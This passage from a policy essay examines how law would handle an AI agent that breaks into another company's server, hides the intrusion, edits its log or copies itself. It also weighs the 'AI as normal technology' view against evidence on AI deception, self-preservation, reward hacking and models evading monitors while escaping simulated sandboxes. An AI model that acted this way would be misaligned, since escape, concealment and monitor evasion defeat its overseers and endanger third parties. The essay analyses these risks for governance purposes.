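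This argument is convincing once an agent has entered someone else's system, but much weaker for the months before, when the developer could still have prevented the escape. Ordinary law doesn't require a developer to test whether its agent would hide its actions, or to tell anyone if the agent does. The threat of a lawsuit gives the developer some reason to be careful, but a company that expects to pay $50,000 for an escape won't delay a release by three months to prevent one.

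Suppose the agent had copied itself to a server that it rented with the developer's money. There would be no break-in and perhaps no victim, so nobody outside the company would have a reason to sue or call the police. Yet this could be more dangerous than breaking into the haulage company's server, because the copy might keep running after the developer shut down the original. A court could order the developer to stop, but someone would first have to learn of the danger and bring a case.

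Gomez and colleagues note that developers see most of the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them. Technology-neutral law could address part of this problem. Aviation authorities investigate near misses as well as crashes, and a legislature could require any organisation to report an automated system that leaves its authorised environment and evades monitoring. That rule would not need a definition of AGI. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework with a duty to report near misses, so laws about AI models have the same gap as older law.

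A near-miss rule would still apply only after an escape. To require tests before an escape, legislators must specify which systems to test, because testing every warehouse scheduler for deception would be wasteful. They need some way to identify capable, autonomous models, even one as rough as a compute threshold.

### If a hospital is using the agent

Now suppose the developer has released the agent, and a hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients need help first. The agent again enters another company's server and hides this, but no patient is harmed.

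The use-based rules would now cover the agent, because emergency triage is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Once those rules begin, the supplier must give the hospital a way to stop the agent. The research exemption is also no longer in dispute, and the AI Office could restrict or recall the underlying model. But the developer still might not have to report the intrusion under the high-risk rules, because the definition of a serious incident requires harm. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only those rules, not reports under Article 55, so a company that supplies both the model and the hospital system has to work out two reporting duties.

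In California, SB 53's exclusion for evaluations no longer matters, so the developer has a harder time explaining why it didn't report the deception. In China, the non-binding agent policy calls for filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors, which would probably include emergency medicine. Korea's only reporting provision still concerns finance.

The answer changes most in New South Wales, if the hospital belongs to a state agency. Staff would have to ask about shutdown and deception before using the agent, and could stop using it afterwards. State guidance on agents also tells agencies to define when people must intervene and to review an agent's output regularly, according to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*. It is unclear whether agencies do this reliably. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that all ten agencies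 in an audit keep a register of their AI, but only four record which systems they have formally assessed.

### If many people die

Finally, suppose that the server controls the hospital's oxygen supply, and the agent's intrusion kills 60 patients. This case meets almost every threshold in this section. Under Europe's high-risk rules, the supplier has ten days to report a death, or two days if the agent has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. California's reporting duty also applies, and the death toll is high enough to count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

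Korea's AI act still has no reporting channel, but that hardly matters once people have died. Police in any country will investigate the deaths, families will sue, and the hospital will switch off the agent without waiting for an AI regulator. The developer can't easily claim the product was only a prototype, and its lawyers will have to explain the edited log.

Stopping the agent everywhere would still be hard if the developer had published the model's weights. As Just Security points out about Kimi K3, a ban can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

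## Is the diffusion framing a mistake?

Crowding out loss-of-control risk hardly matters if AI is very unlikely to escape human control. Some serious researchers think governments should treat AI much like electricity and shouldn't design policy around superintelligence. Their account of how technologies spread through an economy is persuasive, but their argument is weaker for the companies that build the most capable models, because a system can be dangerous inside those companies before anyone else adopts it.

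### AI as a normal technology

The best-known defence of this outlook is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

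Much of their argument is about speed. A laboratory may invent a better method in months, but then someone has to build a useful product with it, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. Headline figures for AI can hide a similar delay. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

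Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped list about 50 uses of software that predicts people's futures in order to make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Slow adoption gives hospitals a chance to find the flaws in such tools before every hospital uses them.

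Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A model may write excellent malicious code, but it has little power if its computer has no network connection. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep those systems from gaining power. Engineers already know how to give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and halt it automatically when it crosses a limit.

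This approach could fail if a system can talk people into giving it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Stix and colleagues are less confident and advise organisations to plan for future systems that manipulate users into granting extra permissions.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for catastrophic risks by building resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They think drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly because they worry about concentrated power. If a government licensed only three companies to build powerful models, it would have fewer to supervise, but a fault in one company's agent might affect a third of the country's devices.

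*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the argument in September 2025. It said that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. It argued that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power are external. It also said that resilience matters for more diffuse harms, after chatbots' effects on some users' mental health had surprised most observers.

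None of this depends on AI progress stalling, so the rapid advances of 2026 don't refute it. But the same essay's claim that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement now looks doubtful.

### Ding on national strength

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, gives governments a different reason to care about diffusion. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain lasting economic strength more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. It also trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. Japan later led in important parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, which used computers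 more widely.

Ding's theory supports programmes like AI Plus, and Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, also recommend promoting diffusion. But we can't use a theory of national strength to judge whether AI might escape control. Ding's theory even weakens the common argument that any delay from safety rules will lose the race with China. If strength comes mostly from wide use, a country loses fairly little when its best laboratory spends three more months testing a model.

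### What faster adoption changes

Slow diffusion is reassuring only if it stays slow, and adoption programmes such as AI Plus aim to speed it up. Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation with some of the delay in dangerous uses, citing the EU's strict rules for high-risk AI, which the EU has since postponed. So a person can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's description of how technologies spread and still oppose a policy of spreading AI as fast as possible.

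Adoption also gives AI systems more of the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to deny them. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push organisations into giving more capable systems wider permissions in more critical settings. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring likewise explains that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

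Systems also become harder to withdraw. Suppose the car-parts factory's scheduler at first only suggests shifts. Three years later it also orders parts and books lorries, and the planners who used to do this have left. The manager can still switch the scheduler off, but doing so will stop the factory too.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to limit this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Market pressure works when failures are visible and the company bears the harm, but it works less well when a system performs perfectly for three years and then fails once in a way that mostly harms other people.

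### Danger inside the laboratory

The claim that risks arise at deployment fits the summer's incidents badly, since an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools is already a kind of deployment, and that ordinary computer security failed. That reply has some merit. After its own incident, the AI Security Institute restricted agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar methods like these. But developers have to use them inside their laboratories, and use-based rules don't require that.

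Diffusion is also unusually fast inside an AI company. A developer can start using its own improved coding agent the day it is ready, while a hospital has to buy a new tool, test it and train its staff. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, though people still direct the experiments.

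METR, in a report that Anthropic commissioned, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and that it redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Without that evidence, outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

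Some harm may also be permanent. Governments often learn to manage a technology through its failures. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading may have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, regulators introduced new circuit breakers. That approach works only if people survive the failure and can correct it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This seems right, because the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to a machine that, unlike a generator, can copy itself. But the objection shows only that a permanent disaster is possible, and its likelihood depends partly on how models behave.

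### How strong is the evidence?

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

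A study that clearly failed on any of these points counted as "speculative", however striking its result. A study that needed caution on most points counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one that did well on most points counted as strong evidence. The researchers then combined the studies. For example, one study found that models could replicate themselves, while another found that they lacked some of the necessary skills. The two studies were about equally sound, so the researchers rated replication "speculative".

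The researchers also estimated how the verdicts would change with stricter or more generous scoring:

| Property | Studies | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness (such as recognising a test) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
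| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training is scored) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
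| Learning the wrong goal | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study got full marks for realism. Both studies of self-preservation, for instance, put models in artificial crises and gave them strong hints about what was at stake. Some of this evidence may never improve much, because nobody can responsibly release a model to see whether it would spread.

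The researchers therefore recommend continued monitoring, more realistic tests and incident reporting. They also warn that regulators who overestimate the risk may neglect more immediate and measurable harms. Three of the six are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, so they had no obvious motive to understate the danger.

The review doesn't assess the summer's incidents, because its search for studies ended in August 2025 and the newest models it covers date from the middle of that year. The incidents provide some of the realism that the studies lacked, since agents attacked real companies and deceived real people. But OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test, which is weak evidence that they would seek lasting power. The review's conclusion about situational awareness may also be out of date, because TC260's reported cases include models that recognised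 they were being tested.

AISI's directors gave a more alarming judgement in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

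Part of their evidence was the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete by itself. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five. That is a change from nearly tripling each year to growing more than fivefold.

This trend measures capability and is little evidence of power or intentions. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI, published with the letter, acknowledges that progress could slow as well as speed up and that people still set research priorities. Still, the directors' judgement is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's "nowhere close". AISI also tests models before release, so it has seen evidence that most outside researchers haven't.

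AISI's next publication challenges the normal-technology view more directly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. The accompanying summary, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

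This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on monitoring to control systems that may not be aligned. In their 2025 follow-up they wrote that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AISI's results don't show that models would try to escape without being told to, and a model without network access is confined whether or not anyone can read its reasoning. But if monitoring becomes less reliable, developers and their customers will have to restrict agents' access more tightly. Programmes that reward rapid adoption push them to loosen those restrictions.

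### What frontier vocabulary misses

Lawmakers who concentrate on frontier models miss some risks too. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. If its developer published the weights, anyone with suitable computers could run it, and it would be as good at breaking into a company's computers as the earlier model. The European Commission can add a smaller model to its list, but only after noticing the danger.

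Compute thresholds also apply to each model separately. The factory's scheduler, its supplier's ordering agent and the haulier's booking agent might all be small and well tested. If a late delivery led the scheduler to order twice as many parts, the supplier's agent might raise its prices and prompt other factories' agents to stockpile. A shortage could result even if every agent followed its instructions. Stix and colleagues recommend checking for cascading failures across connected systems before deployment. The officials who run an adoption programme may know better than a frontier regulator which systems are connected.

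They are also better placed to notice gradual dependence. The October review leaves out passive loss of control, and SB 53 largely does too, so neither would cover a health service that gradually lost the ability to work without AI. An official who already counts the hospitals using AI could also ask how many could manage for a week without it.

Frontier language can also draw attention away from the people who set up a system. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and obscures important issues. One such issue in the summer's incidents is who gave the agents internet access.

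Many everyday harms don't involve a frontier model. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Survey experiments suggest that people can worry about both these harms and existential risk. But even if lawmakers share both concerns, a law that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not cover Epic's sepsis tool.
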